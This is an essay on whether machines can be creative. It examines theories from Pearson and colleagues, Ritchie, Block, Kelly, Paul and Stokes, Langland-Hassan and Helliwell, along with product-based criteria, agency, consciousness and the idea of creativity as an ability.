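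Pearson and colleagues build a theory on this idea. In their view, people who call something creative are inferring that it has a stable capacity to produce new and valuable things, and the most obvious evidence of that capacity is that it keeps producing them. If a black box repeatedly produced masterpieces, they say, we would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about its intentions. A machine that made one good painting and then broke down wouldn't qualify. They discuss a possible counterexample in Emily Brontë, whose only novel was *Wuthering Heights*. But she took a long time over it, planned it and overcame many obstacles, which is good evidence that she could have written another.

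So far this supports the critics, but performance isn't the only evidence of ability. An engineer can tell from the drawings that a bridge will carry a lorry. Looking inside a machine can also overturn what its performance suggested. In the eighteenth century, an automaton known as the Turk appeared to play excellent chess against people across Europe, but a human player hidden in the cabinet was making the moves. Pearson and colleagues themselves count knowledge of a system's design as evidence of its abilities.

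Some facts about a machine's insides can matter to whether it is creative, but the fact that it is physical does not. The chess-playing Turk had a man hidden in its cabinet, which explains how the machine could win without being able to play. The fact that the Turk was a physical object explains nothing about its chess, because the man was a physical object too.

People also disagree about what kind of ability creativity is. Some define it as the ability to produce new and valuable things, which a machine with a long record of doing so has. Others add that the things must be produced by using one's imagination, and the record is only indirect evidence of that.

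### Double standard

The psychologist Teresa Amabile, quoted by Pearson and colleagues, said in 2020 that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". She thinks we have to accept their verdict if they find a product novel compared with others in its domain and appropriate for some task or problem.

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) defends a similar policy by pointing to how we judge people. We can examine a poem, compare it with others and perhaps find out which of them the poet had read. We routinely call poems creative even though we usually don't know what mental or emotional process produced them. Ritchie concluded that we should judge programs on the same kind of evidence and ignore their inner workings, even though we could inspect them. He admitted that this might be his most contentious assumption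 and that Boden disagreed.

Ritchie is right that we rarely know how a poet's mind works, but that doesn't mean we don't care. *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, by Colton, Cook and colleagues, describes what happens when artists refuse to say anything about themselves or their methods. Audiences fill the gap with stories, usually flattering ones, such as a painter in a Parisian garret who sells pictures for meals. By default, they assume that the artist is creative. If readers find out that a poet copied the poems from a dead friend's notebook, they stop giving the poet credit, even though they have learned nothing about how the poet's brain works.

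People may therefore be applying the same standard to poets and machines but starting from different assumptions. They assume that a poet wrote a poem in roughly the way they would have, but they make no such assumption about a machine.

Ned Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that human judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thinking seems machinish, or accept a mindless one. His example of the second mistake is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that looked for keywords. If you typed a sentence about your father, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

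I think the charge is fair against someone who demands proof of inner feeling from machines but never from people. It is much less fair against someone with a specific reason to think that a particular machine got its poem in a way that would earn a person no credit.

### Immunity to evidence

A perfect forgery of a ten-pound note isn't a ten-pound note, whatever its paper and ink are like. Nobody regards this as a mere trick with definitions, because other evidence does count, such as a record of who printed the note. Likewise, someone can deny that a poem settles whether its author is creative and still be open to evidence about how the author wrote it.

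If the argument from physical nature is right, nothing we learn about a machine can count in favour of its being creative, because no discovery about how it works could show that it isn't physical. Turing noticed a similar attitude in his critics. They weren't impressed by a description of how a machine could do something they had thought impossible, because any method a machine uses must be mechanical and they thought of mechanical methods as "really rather base". Only evidence against premise 2, such as the evidence in the parity reply, could count against the argument.

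The product-first view has a similar problem, however. If we define creativity as producing new and valuable things, no discovery about how a machine works can count against its being creative. Ritchie had a good reason to adopt such a definition for research. He wanted to find out which kinds of program lead to creative behaviour, and he couldn't investigate that if the definition already named the right kind. But this doesn't show that the definition captures what people mean by "creative", which Ritchie also wanted it to do. Pearson and colleagues reject Amabile's view on this point, arguing that most people think the process matters at least sometimes, for example when someone makes a beautiful painting by accident.

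### Ritchie's criteria

Under Ritchie's proposal for judging creativity by results, judges rate each of a program's outputs between 0 and 1 for typicality and for value. Typicality is how clearly the output belongs to the kind of thing the program is supposed to make, and value is how good it is. The people who tested JAPE's punning riddles had asked almost the same questions, namely whether each riddle was a joke and how funny it was.

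In Ritchie's approach, judges don't rate novelty directly, because their idea of what is original would depend on everything they had ever read, and he was interested in what was new for the program. He divided novelty into two parts, being untypical and being absent from what he called the inspiring set. That set contains the examples that influenced how the program was built or that it draws on when it runs.

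From these ingredients he constructed 18 criteria. The sixth gives credit for work that is good but unconventional:

(number of outputs that are both good and untypical) ÷ (number of all outputs) > θ

Here θ is a threshold that the assessor chooses. The assessor also has to decide how high a value counts as good and how low a typicality counts as untypical. Suppose that a program for writing sonnets produces ten poems, and that judges give them these invented ratings:

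| Poem | Typicality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Here a poem counts as good if its value is at least 0.7, and as untypical if its typicality is at most 0.5. Poems 2, 3, 7 and 10 are good, and poems 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 are untypical. Poems 3, 7 and 10 are both, so the score is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The program meets the criterion if θ is 0.25 and fails if θ is 0.5.

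Other criteria compare the same three poems with different groups. The three make up 0.6 of the 5 untypical poems and 0.75 of the 4 good ones. The last figure does not reflect how many poor poems the program also produced, which may or may not be what an assessor wants.

The score depends heavily on the thresholds. If a poem needs a value of 0.75 to count as good, poems 2 and 10 no longer qualify and the score on the sixth criterion falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Ritchie reports a real case in which volunteers rated 168 four-line stanzas that Pablo Gervás's program WASP had based on a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet. The share that was good and untypical ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, depending on where Gervás set the thresholds. Ritchie suggested basing the thresholds on how judges rate work by people.

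Researchers who used Ritchie's criteria tended to treat them as a checklist, but he had meant them as a repertoire to choose from. Some of the criteria conflict, since a few reward typical work and others untypical work. In a tutorial, Lamb and co-authors (2018) question the reliability and validity of many proposals for evaluating creative programs. Ritchie didn't claim to have shown that any program was creative. He wanted people who argue about the question to say what they would measure.

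### Copies

Suppose that poem 7, the best of the ten, matches a poem in the inspiring set word for word. The judges' ratings don't change, and neither does the program's score of 0.3 on the sixth criterion. Ritchie's eighteenth criterion, which is designed for this situation, first removes every output in the inspiring set. That leaves nine poems, of which two are good and untypical, so the score is 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22.

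If the program had altered one comma, though, poem 7 would no longer be identical to the original and the score would return to 0.3. Ritchie considered this an important weakness and proposed measuring how far apart two works are, so that near-copies would count as copies.

We can't apply such a measure to a poem on its own, because novelty depends on history. If Boden's twelve-year-old had read *Macbeth*, she could have written the same sentence about sleep and knitting, but the idea wouldn't have been P-creative, so we have to know what she had read to judge whether it was.

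Amabile can deal with part of this problem, because she asks judges to compare a product with others in its domain. An expert who knows thousands of sonnets can recognise a stale one without knowing who wrote it. But if two sonnets are identical, even the expert needs to know where they came from, including which was written first and whether the second author had seen the first author's.

The computer scientist Dan Ventura makes the difficulty worse with a thought experiment in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*. His imaginary program, RASTER, fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random. It then picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white and compares the two. If they nearly match, RASTER prints its own picture. Otherwise it starts again. There are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible grids, a number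 with more than 47,000 digits, so in practice RASTER would never print anything.

Most of Ritchie's criteria don't apply to RASTER, because it has no inspiring set and Ventura uses a single rating for both typicality and value. As Ventura requires an increasingly close match, RASTER meets all three remaining criteria. One of them is the criterion for avoiding replication, even though everything RASTER prints is nearly a copy of a picture on the web. The web pictures don't count as an inspiring set because they don't guide its search. Ventura says RASTER is definitely not creative. One of his suggested repairs is to count the attempts a program discards, but the finished picture doesn't show that number, just as it doesn't show what guided the search.

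Researchers can sometimes uncover the relevant history by experiment. Ritchie describes a test he devised with Simon Colton and Alison Pease, in which they remove some of a program's knowledge and see which good outputs disappear. Suppose they remove a list of words from a poetry program, and it stops producing some poems that already existed but still produces all its good new ones. The programmer then seems to have added the list to get those existing poems. The researchers still judge the program by its outputs, but they compare its outputs with and without the removed knowledge.

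### Stored masterpieces

A machine could also produce wonderful poems by looking them up. If someone stored a thousand unpublished masterpieces in a computer and had it print one whenever a visitor asked for a poem, the visitors would see new and valuable work, but the credit would belong to whoever wrote the poems. This is a larger version of Turing's recorded sonnet, and his viva would expose it, because the computer could not answer questions about scansion or Mr Pickwick.

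Block described a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types something, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would do as well as a person in any hour-long exam, including a viva about a sonnet. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

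Nobody could build this machine. If the judge's first remark is 500 characters long and uses only letters and spaces, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible remarks, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's objection to equating intelligence with the right behaviour still stands, because it requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But when a real machine answers unexpected questions well, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table.

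McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is as stupid as it looks. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them, as with a table of sines. In principle, an automatic procedure could turn a program that fully modelled a human mind into a table like Block's, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too, since it is only an optimised version of the same program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also criticises Block, but argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

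McDermott's reply is less convincing for creativity than for intelligence. If a program composed the poems while the table was being filled, it seems natural to say that the creative work happened then and that the machine is now only retrieving the results. Whether or not we accept this, we are asking how the poems got into the table, which we can't learn from the poems themselves. The same goes for Pearson and colleagues' black box. If we opened it and found a drawer full of poems by a forgotten writer, most of us would stop calling the box creative, because we had assumed that it was making the poems.

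Block denied that his conclusion was a prejudice in favour of human beings. He imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work in very different ways, and said it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His objection to the table is that it only looks things up, which would be equally true of a table made of living neurons.

### Seeing how the software works

Colton and colleagues, who build programs that paint pictures and design video games, argue that people consider how software works when they judge the value of what it makes. They compare creativity to colour, which, unlike mass, depends partly on the perceiver in John Locke's account. In their view, nobody can say whether a person or program is creative independently of how people perceive and interpret it.

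Colton and colleagues describe a practical problem they call the humanity gap. Readers of an anonymous poem can imagine a poet, but most people know too little about programming to imagine anything comparable about a program. Colton and colleagues worry that blind comparisons make this worse, because people learn from them how much they miss the human connection. They recommend that software explain itself. It could first give its pictures titles, then write commentaries and stories about how it made them, and eventually discuss its work with people, much as Turing had proposed.

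Colton and colleagues allow that the stories told about how a work was made may include fictions, which raises a difficulty for their view. A program that invents a moving account of how it wrote a poem may seem more creative to its readers, although neither the poem nor the way it was written has changed. If creativity depends on perception, the invented account makes the program more creative. If that seems wrong, it is because we want the account to be true, which means we care about the process itself as well as how people see it. Colton and colleagues are right that audiences don't judge by the product alone, but that leaves open which facts about the process should influence them.

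### Evidence that something could defeat

If being creative just meant producing new and valuable things, premise 2 would be false, because wholly physical machines produce such things. But anyone who believes premise 2 will reject that definition, and the copied poem and the stored masterpieces give other reasons to reject it.

The critics need only the weaker claim that when something keeps producing new and valuable work, this is evidence of creativity, unless we learn something that undermines the evidence. For example, we might learn that it copied the work or looked it up in a table. We would withdraw credit from a human poet for either of those reasons, but not because the poet is a physical object, so being physical can't be a good reason to withdraw credit from a machine.

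This answers the argument from physical nature, but it doesn't establish that any machine is creative. Other facts might undermine the evidence, for example that the machine didn't intend to make anything. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* argues that tests of novelty and value can't establish whether a system takes part in the process that gives a work its meaning and consequences. Someone who wants to credit a language model with its sonnet has to show, by something other than the sonnet's quality, either that the model takes part in such a process or that creativity doesn't require it.

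## The case that results are not enough

Gaut imagines you walking through a painter's studio and knocking over some pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. He says you weren't creative, because the result was pure luck. Pearson and colleagues count this example among the strongest objections to defining creativity as originality plus value, since the picture has both. Amabile's judges see only the canvas, so they couldn't know it was luck.

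The philosopher Sean Kelly uses a more familiar accident in *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), an essay for MIT Technology Review. If a monkey at a typewriter happened to type *Othello*, we wouldn't count it as a great playwright. A monkey hitting 27 keys at random has about 1 chance in 6 × 10²⁵ of typing even the 18 characters "Tush never tell me", roughly the play's opening words. If a real monkey produced the whole play, a sensible observer would suspect a trick before luck, so the example works only because Kelly tells us it was an accident.

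Sunsets aren't accidents in this sense, since they follow quite regularly from the position of the sun and the state of the air. Yet Paul and Stokes point out in *Attributing Creativity* that calling a sunset creative would seem to be nonsense. A sunset can be beautiful or breathtaking, but they think it can't be creative because no agent is involved in producing it.

None of these examples depends on what the person or animal is made of. The person who knocks over the paint has a human brain, and the monkey has a brain much like ours. If the examples succeed, they show that something with a biological brain can produce a new and valuable thing without being creative.

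Most theories about what the right process would be don't mention material either. Paul and Stokes review several of these theories. Some psychologists think that a creative process can't follow a clear path to a solution, and others think that it must involve some blind variation, which can range from random guesses to a rough search. Kronfeldner thinks that it must be spontaneous and can't be copying. Any of these conditions could exclude a particular program, but finding out would require examining how the program works.

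### Intentions and praise

Paul and Stokes favour the agency condition, according to which a creative act is one that an agent performs intentionally. They offer three arguments for it but say that none is conclusive alone.

One argument is about how people defend their judgements of creativity. In an example from Paul and Stokes, Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative, and Phil asks why. Paul and Stokes think she is more likely to describe how Pollock worked than to say that the painting looked unlike earlier ones. She would probably say that he dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, in a kind of trance, and left footprints and cigarette butts behind. They conclude that her judgement about the painting was also, implicitly, a judgement about how he made it.

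This is good evidence that people care about process, but weaker evidence that they care about intention. Pollock presumably didn't intend the cigarette butts. Maggie may also be citing his methods as evidence of something else, such as his ability to make more paintings like this one.

Paul and Stokes's second argument uses sentences like "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it." They say that anyone who seriously said this would have misunderstood the word "creative". The sentence sounds worse than "This valley is beautiful, but no one is responsible for it," but that is partly because everyone knows Picasso painted *Guernica*. "Evolution found a creative solution to flight, but no one is responsible for it" sounds much better, and people do say such things.

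For the third argument, Paul and Stokes describe two imaginary worlds. In one, beautiful objects and useful tools simply appear when anyone needs them. In the other, the inhabitants make these things by instinct, as easily as we breathe and without intending to. Paul and Stokes find no creativity in either world.

They are clearly right that creativity is missing from the world where things just appear, because nobody in it makes anything. The world of instinct is harder to judge. If its inhabitants are like spiders, which spin the same kind of web again and again, few people would call them creative. But if a new kind of flood threatens their houses and they instinctively build a new and ingenious kind of dam, it is much less obvious that they lack creativity.

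Behind these arguments is a simpler one about praise:

1. To call people creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for people who are responsible for what they did.
3. People are responsible in this way only for what they do intentionally.
4. So people are creative only when they act intentionally.

Stokes and Paul, in a passage that Langland-Hassan quotes, say that snowflakes and sand dunes can be new and beautiful although water and wind deserve no praise for them. They say it isn't clear that computer programs are really creative, because it isn't clear that programs are really agents. This is much more cautious than claiming that machines can't be creative in principle.

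Whether the argument works depends on what kind of praise "creative" expresses. Someone who accidentally drops a twenty-pound note into a busker's hat isn't generous, because generosity requires the right intention. "Intelligent" is also a compliment, but people can deserve it without being responsible for their intelligence. The agency condition follows easily if "creative" is like "generous", but premise 2 is false if it is like "intelligent".

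The spilled paint example doesn't settle this, because both comparisons explain it. Knocking over the pots was neither intentional nor a sign of any ability to paint.

A defender of the condition might say that the people who write a machine's programs, choose its training data and type the requests are the agents behind it. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can accurately foresee what the system will make. But Pollock couldn't have drawn *White Light* in advance either. If an artist needs only a general intention, a person who asks an image generator for a calm still life in blue may have one, though it is harder to say how much of the result came from that intention.

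### A view of human good

Kelly thinks great art requires more than intention. His main example is Arnold Schoenberg, who rejected conventional tonality and arranged the twelve notes of the scale so that none would dominate. A concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot. Kelly accepts that a program could modify its own rules of composition and produce music just as strange. But people eventually heard in Schoenberg's music a vision of what the world should be, and Kelly argues that we can't interpret a machine's output that way once we know it came from an arbitrary act or an algorithm.

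Kelly requires only that we can properly interpret the work as a response to what society needs, not that the composer be conscious of responding. It's hard to see why this would rule out an algorithm as well as the monkey. The monkey's keystrokes have nothing to do with what anyone values, but a language model's weights depend on an enormous record of what people have praised, mourned and argued about. Kelly can say that the model still has no view of its own, but then he needs an argument that algorithms can't have one. He says that they aren't moral agents and rejects the theory that a mind is a brain running algorithms, which comes close to assuming what he needs to show.

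His argument also depends partly on what machines are made of. He writes that AI would need "new materials that are the basis of being human" to get beyond its present limits, and he allows that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person would qualify. But he doesn't say what those materials contribute to a vision of human good.

Kelly's argument covers less than its title suggests. Most composers never change what people understand music to be, and Kelly accepts that ordinary creativity is different in kind from Schoenberg's. He says that the Go program AlphaGo was creative in "some important sense", but that Go is a toy domain because a good strategy is simply one that wins. He also allows that a machine that produced a clever proof of a hard open problem might count as a creative mathematician.

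Kelly's best example of results not being enough may be special relativity. FitzGerald, Lorentz and Poincaré had written down equations of the theory before Einstein, but Einstein gets the credit because he understood what the equations meant. The example doesn't fully separate understanding from results, because Einstein's paper also contained an argument that theirs lacked.

The psychologist Mark Runco is equally reluctant to credit machines, although he helped write the standard definition of creativity. Pearson and colleagues report that in 2023 he called AI's output "pseudo-creativity" and said it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions. He later wrote of AI's "ostensible" creativity in *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering*. The standard definition requires only originality and effectiveness, and a machine's poem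 may have both, so Runco has to add a requirement to exclude it.

Pearson and colleagues object that Runco's view implies people are misusing the word "creative", at a time when authors and journalists increasingly apply it to AI. This objection isn't decisive, because common usage can be wrong. People used to call whales fish, but biologists had found important differences between them, including how they breathe and what they descended from. Runco needs to show that intentions mark a comparably important difference between poets and machines, and calling machine creativity "pseudo" doesn't show that.

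### Consciousness

Bringsjord gave a more general argument in his review of *The Creative Mind*:

1. Creativity requires consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the creator.
2. No computer could ever be conscious in this sense.
3. So no computer can ever be creative.

Bringsjord supports the first premise with the example of fiction writing. He says that a sophisticated author has to adopt the characters' points of view, and that anything that adopts a point of view must have one itself.

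However, "adopting a point of view" can mean two things. To write Iago's lines, an author has to work out what Iago knows, what he wants and what he thinks Othello believes. A program can do some of this by keeping a separate record of what each character has seen, just as a chess program calculates its opponent's best reply. The author may also imagine what it feels like to be Iago, and perhaps only a conscious being can do that. Bringsjord needs to show that good fiction requires authors to imagine what a character feels as well as work out what the character thinks. Even if he succeeded, the argument wouldn't extend to fugues or proofs, which have no characters.

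Bringsjord had also spent three years on a well-funded project to build a storytelling program and came away convinced that the available techniques wouldn't work. That experience was reasonable evidence in 1994. It is much weaker evidence now that language models write stories whose characters act on mistaken beliefs, though he could deny that these stories are sophisticated enough.

The second premise may be impossible to establish at present. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that we have no solid scientific evidence on whether an AI could be conscious. In his view, people who think consciousness is biological and people who think it depends on functional organisation both overestimate what the evidence shows. If he is right, someone who accepts Bringsjord's first premise should be agnostic about whether computers can be creative.

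Langland-Hassan attacks the first premise instead. Songwriters often say their best ideas come when they aren't consciously trying. Paul Simon said he tries not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young said of writing, "As soon as I start thinking, I quit", and he starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere. Langland-Hassan concludes that if creative work can come from the subconscious, a machine might do it without being conscious at all.

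This doesn't quite follow. Young is conscious throughout: he hears the idea, recognises that it is good and decides to go on. The example shows that an idea can originate unconsciously, as Kronfeldner's remarks on spontaneity would also lead us to expect. It doesn't show that a being with no consciousness could do the rest. A defender of the agency condition can also point out that Young sits down and stops on purpose. To extend the example to machines, Langland-Hassan needs the further claim that recognising a good idea doesn't require consciousness either, which may well be true, but we can't settle it from the songwriters' reports.

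### A moral decision

In *The Creative Mind*, Boden discussed another argument for refusing to call computers creative, which she called the non-human argument. On this view, calling a computer really creative would mean admitting it to the community of beings whose purposes and interests matter to us. People have to decide whether to do that, and no discovery about the computer could settle the question.

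This helps to explain Boden's early doubts about whether a computer could really be creative. In a passage Bringsjord quotes, she described the question as "hypothetical moral decision-making about imaginary artificial creatures" and set it aside as irrelevant to understanding human creativity. Kelly also links creativity to moral status. He says that if a machine could persuade physicists of its ideas as well as Einstein did, we would have to grant it the dignity and moral worth of a human being.

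People who make the non-human argument are being honest. They feel that something would be lost if machines counted as creative, and they may be expressing a concern about how we ought to treat machines, or one another. But creativity and moral importance often don't occur together. A newborn baby's interests matter a great deal, although the baby has created nothing, and we can call a chess program strong without owing it anything.

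If we had to decide whether a machine's interests matter, we would want to know whether it has any, for example whether anything can hurt it. Whether it writes good sonnets seems a poor way to tell. Someone who refuses to call machines "creative" on moral grounds also can't use that refusal as evidence that machines lack some ability, because the refusal isn't based on what they can do.

### Does agency require consciousness?

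People who accept the agency condition disagree about what agency is. Pearson and colleagues take the usual version to require goals that the agent consciously represents and desires. Others require much less. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute intentions to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, it helps to say that a chess program is trying to capture the queen, but not that a pocket calculator is trying to add correctly, because we can already predict what the calculator will do from knowing that it adds.

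Helliwell (2025) argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* that the reasons for requiring agency call only for a minimal kind, defined by goals, and not for intentional action, which many people think requires mental states. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* takes a similar position, while firmly denying that results are enough. It lists ten requirements, including representing an environment, identifying a conflict in it, intervening, observing the consequences and revising what to look at next. It treats intention as goal-directed intervention that is sensitive to consequences and doesn't presuppose consciousness. A model that only prints a sonnet would fall short of this standard, but one that detected that readers misunderstood a line and rewrote it would come closer.

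*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models are creative if we judge them by their outputs, but lack important aspects of the creative process. They can choose their next action, but they have neither liberty nor agency because they passively follow a program and can't refuse to respond. The paper connects all these problems to their lack of consciousness. The point about refusing is odd, since a programmer could easily add an option to print nothing, and this would hardly turn a program into an agent.

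Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) make a better version of the complaint in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, arguing that creative programs generally can't explain why they create anything without eventually referring to their designers' goals and values. A program might change a word to fix the metre, and fix the metre to please readers, but it aims to please readers only because someone built it that way. A poet's desire to please also came from somewhere, whether upbringing or evolution, but unlike the program's goals, it may now serve the poet rather than someone else.

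In a 2026 paper that Pearson and colleagues discuss, McClelland concludes that the argument over agency ends in a "dialectical stalemate". People who believe in machine creativity can say, without giving anything up, that agency doesn't require consciousness, while those who don't can say that agency without consciousness isn't real agency.

A program might draft a poem, compare it with what the reader asked for, delete a weak line and try another. Both sides can agree about every line it writes and deletes but disagree about whether it is acting for a purpose or only doing something that resembles it, so watching it write more drafts won't settle the question.

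The same thing would happen if we replaced agency with curiosity, as Brainard proposes in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*. Brainard defines curiosity as a motivation to pursue knowledge and similar goods, and argues that present AI models have neither agency nor curiosity. If engineers reward a program for finding new patterns, whether it is curious or only acts curious depends on whether it must feel a motivation to have one.

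The stalemate over whether minimal agency is enough is mostly about praise. Minimal agency is enough if the agency condition was meant to exclude lucky accidents, such as those produced by spilled paint or monkeys, because a program that deletes weak lines isn't succeeding by luck. But it probably isn't enough if the aim was to reserve praise for those who are responsible for what they do, since we don't hold chess programs responsible for their moves.

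### The tuned guitar

Langland-Hassan tries to explain creativity without agency. If you strum a guitar that someone has tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. The harmony is no accident, but the guitar didn't intend it. He thinks that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, across millions of parameters, and that genes and experience have tuned Neil Young. What the network or Young produces can be unintended without being accidental.

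This is a good reply to Gaut. The tuned guitar shows that an unintended result need not be accidental, though defenders of the agency condition often argue as if it must be. The paint spill still doesn't count as creative, because nothing had tuned the pots to produce a picture.

Another problem with the example is that nobody thinks a guitar is creative. It plays the same chord every time, and whoever tuned it deserves the credit for how good it sounds. Snowflakes raise the same problem. They have six sides because of the structure of ice, not by accident, so in a loose sense they have been tuned by physics. A result can therefore be neither accidental nor intended and still not be creative.

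A better account would specify what the system must be tuned for. The engineers tuned the network by keeping changes that brought its output closer to things people had made. Nothing adjusted ice to make snowflakes prettier. But the guitar is also tuned for what it produces, so the account must require variety as well.

Pearson and colleagues make the related criticism that a single success might still be luck, like a monkey occasionally typing a good poem, and that a system might express its tuning by producing the same sort of thing forever. They also think Langland-Hassan dismisses praise too quickly. He suggests that people associate creativity with agency because they like to praise artists and rightly see no sense in praising flukes. If so, the link between creativity and praise is only a habit. Pearson and colleagues reply that even calling an AI creative seems to express something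 like praise.

Langland-Hassan admits that a model trained on nearly everything online may also lack a distinctive voice, and we are often interested in what a work tells us about the individual who made it. The lack of such a voice is a reason to find much AI work dull, but engineers can try to fix it. Langland-Hassan expects that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might do better.

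### Skill and flair

Gaut's own account of creativity goes beyond intention. He says that a creative process must show what he calls flair, and he introduces this requirement by listing cases to exclude. Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, sets out what it involves:

- **A relevant purpose.** This excludes the spilled paint. Making skilful use of a lucky accident is still allowed.
- **Understanding or skill.** This excludes mechanical search. Gaut's example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed rubber with one available substance after another before discovering vulcanisation.
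- **Judgement in applying rules.** This excludes painting by numbers, where someone else has already decided what goes where.
- **An ability to evaluate the work.** This excludes chimpanzees that keep adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

Gaut, relying on Searle, thinks computers lack the understanding that creativity requires. Helliwell notices that Gaut sometimes asks for understanding *or* skill, and proposes that skill is enough. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone has and that one can learn and practise. Most programs can't make good pictures, but image generators learn to do so over many rounds of training. Helliwell also argues that skill doesn't require understanding, since a great athlete may be a hopeless coach.

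The athlete example is only partly convincing. Someone who can't explain how to take a penalty usually still understands football very well, in the sense of knowing what matters and when, so the example separates skill only from the ability to explain it. Helliwell's proposal is still useful because skill is easier to test than understanding.

Her treatment of search is stronger. She points out that Goodyear made his discovery after accidentally dropping a mixture on a hot surface, so Gaut's example is partly another case of luck. A truly systematic search would need some understanding of what to try and what counts as success. Gaut is surely right that checking every possibility is a poor model of creativity, a criticism he makes of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bundy had a similar worry about a theorem prover that settled open questions in mathematics,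 sometimes by generating millions of intermediate formulas. But this objection applies only to brute force, which not every program uses, and it would apply equally to a person who worked that way.

As an example of machine evaluation, Helliwell describes image generators that consist of two networks. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator scores how plausibly each one could belong to the training set. Training then adjusts the generator to raise its scores. This is a kind of evaluation, but the discriminator scores resemblance rather than merit. It also usually runs during training, so the finished generator can make a picture without assessing its quality. In that respect it resembles the chimpanzee. A program that revises its own drafts more plausibly meets Gaut's requirement.

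Helliwell ends up with a non-agential kind of flair, in which a machine has purposes but no intentional mental states. This explains why luck, brute force and painting by numbers seem uncreative, and it gives clear reasons for crediting some programs with creativity and not others. But with this change, Gaut's account no longer explains why creativity is an achievement of an agent, which he wanted it to explain.

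Adrian Currie and Derek Turner, whose 2023 paper Helliwell discusses, go further and apply the idea of flair to evolution. They say a process has flair if it works in the ways Boden described, is sensitive to its context, is spontaneous and prompts inquiry. These features come from goals and understanding in people, but from cycles of mutation, birth and death in evolution, which has no goals.

On Currie and Turner's view, a biologist who calls the eye a creative solution can mean it literally, whereas the agency condition has to treat the remark as a figure of speech. Their view also explains why a sunset is not creative, since it has no means of adapting to whether anything succeeds. But they give up the connection between creativity and praise, because nobody can deserve credit for natural selection. Anyone who thinks the main point of calling something creative is to credit its creator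 will feel that they have changed the subject. Gaut, for one, denies that a tree with an elegant canopy is creative, because it has no desires or beliefs.

### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues try to keep what is attractive about the agency condition without requiring agency. They hold that when people call something creative, they infer that it has a stable ability, and that this ability consists in the right functional organisation, which must be able to produce new and valuable things again in a goal-directed way.

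We rarely observe the organisation directly, so we look for signs of it:

- The system does it repeatedly.
- Its output is neither wholly predictable nor random.
- It announced what it intended to do, and then did it.
- It can explain afterwards how and why it made the work.
- Someone designed it to do this kind of thing.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

No single sign of creativity is necessary. Intentions are very good evidence of creativity, because someone who says "I'm going to write a sonnet about the moon" and then does so probably didn't succeed by chance. But they are not part of what creativity is. Pearson and colleagues think this is why intention seems so important in humans, where we can often learn in detail how someone worked, and why our sense of a machine's creativity tends to be weaker.

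Some invented numbers show why repetition matters. Suppose you think there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a box has the ability to write good poems, in which case half of its poems will be good. Otherwise it strings words together at random and, to be generous, 1 poem in 1,000 turns out good. Each good poem then changes the odds in favour of the ability as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.5 ÷ 0.001)

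The odds against luck start at 1 to 999. One good poem raises them to about 1 to 2, so luck is still the better explanation. If the next poem is also good, they rise to about 250 to 1. Similarly, if a monkey typed *Othello* and we had ruled out every trick, it might be a fluke, but if it typed *King Lear* the next day, luck would no longer be a serious explanation.

Getting good poems from a box repeatedly can't rule out that it holds a drawer of someone else's poems, since the drawer would supply good ones at least as often as a box that can write. You could check by asking for a poem about something that happened this morning, or by opening the box. If you find the drawer, you learn that the box couldn't have produced anything that nobody had put there. On the ability account, how a machine works is relevant because we can use it to predict what the machine would do in cases we haven't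 seen.

The account fits awkward evidence fairly well. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain its poem, it said it had chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB. Amy Kind, another philosopher, thinks that being able to explain one's creative process matters for our judgements of creativity, so on her view GPT-4 did poorly. For Pearson and colleagues, the mistake weakens one sign and doesn't affect the others. GPT-4 plainly could produce rhyming verse, even though, like many artists, it couldn't reliably say how it had done so.

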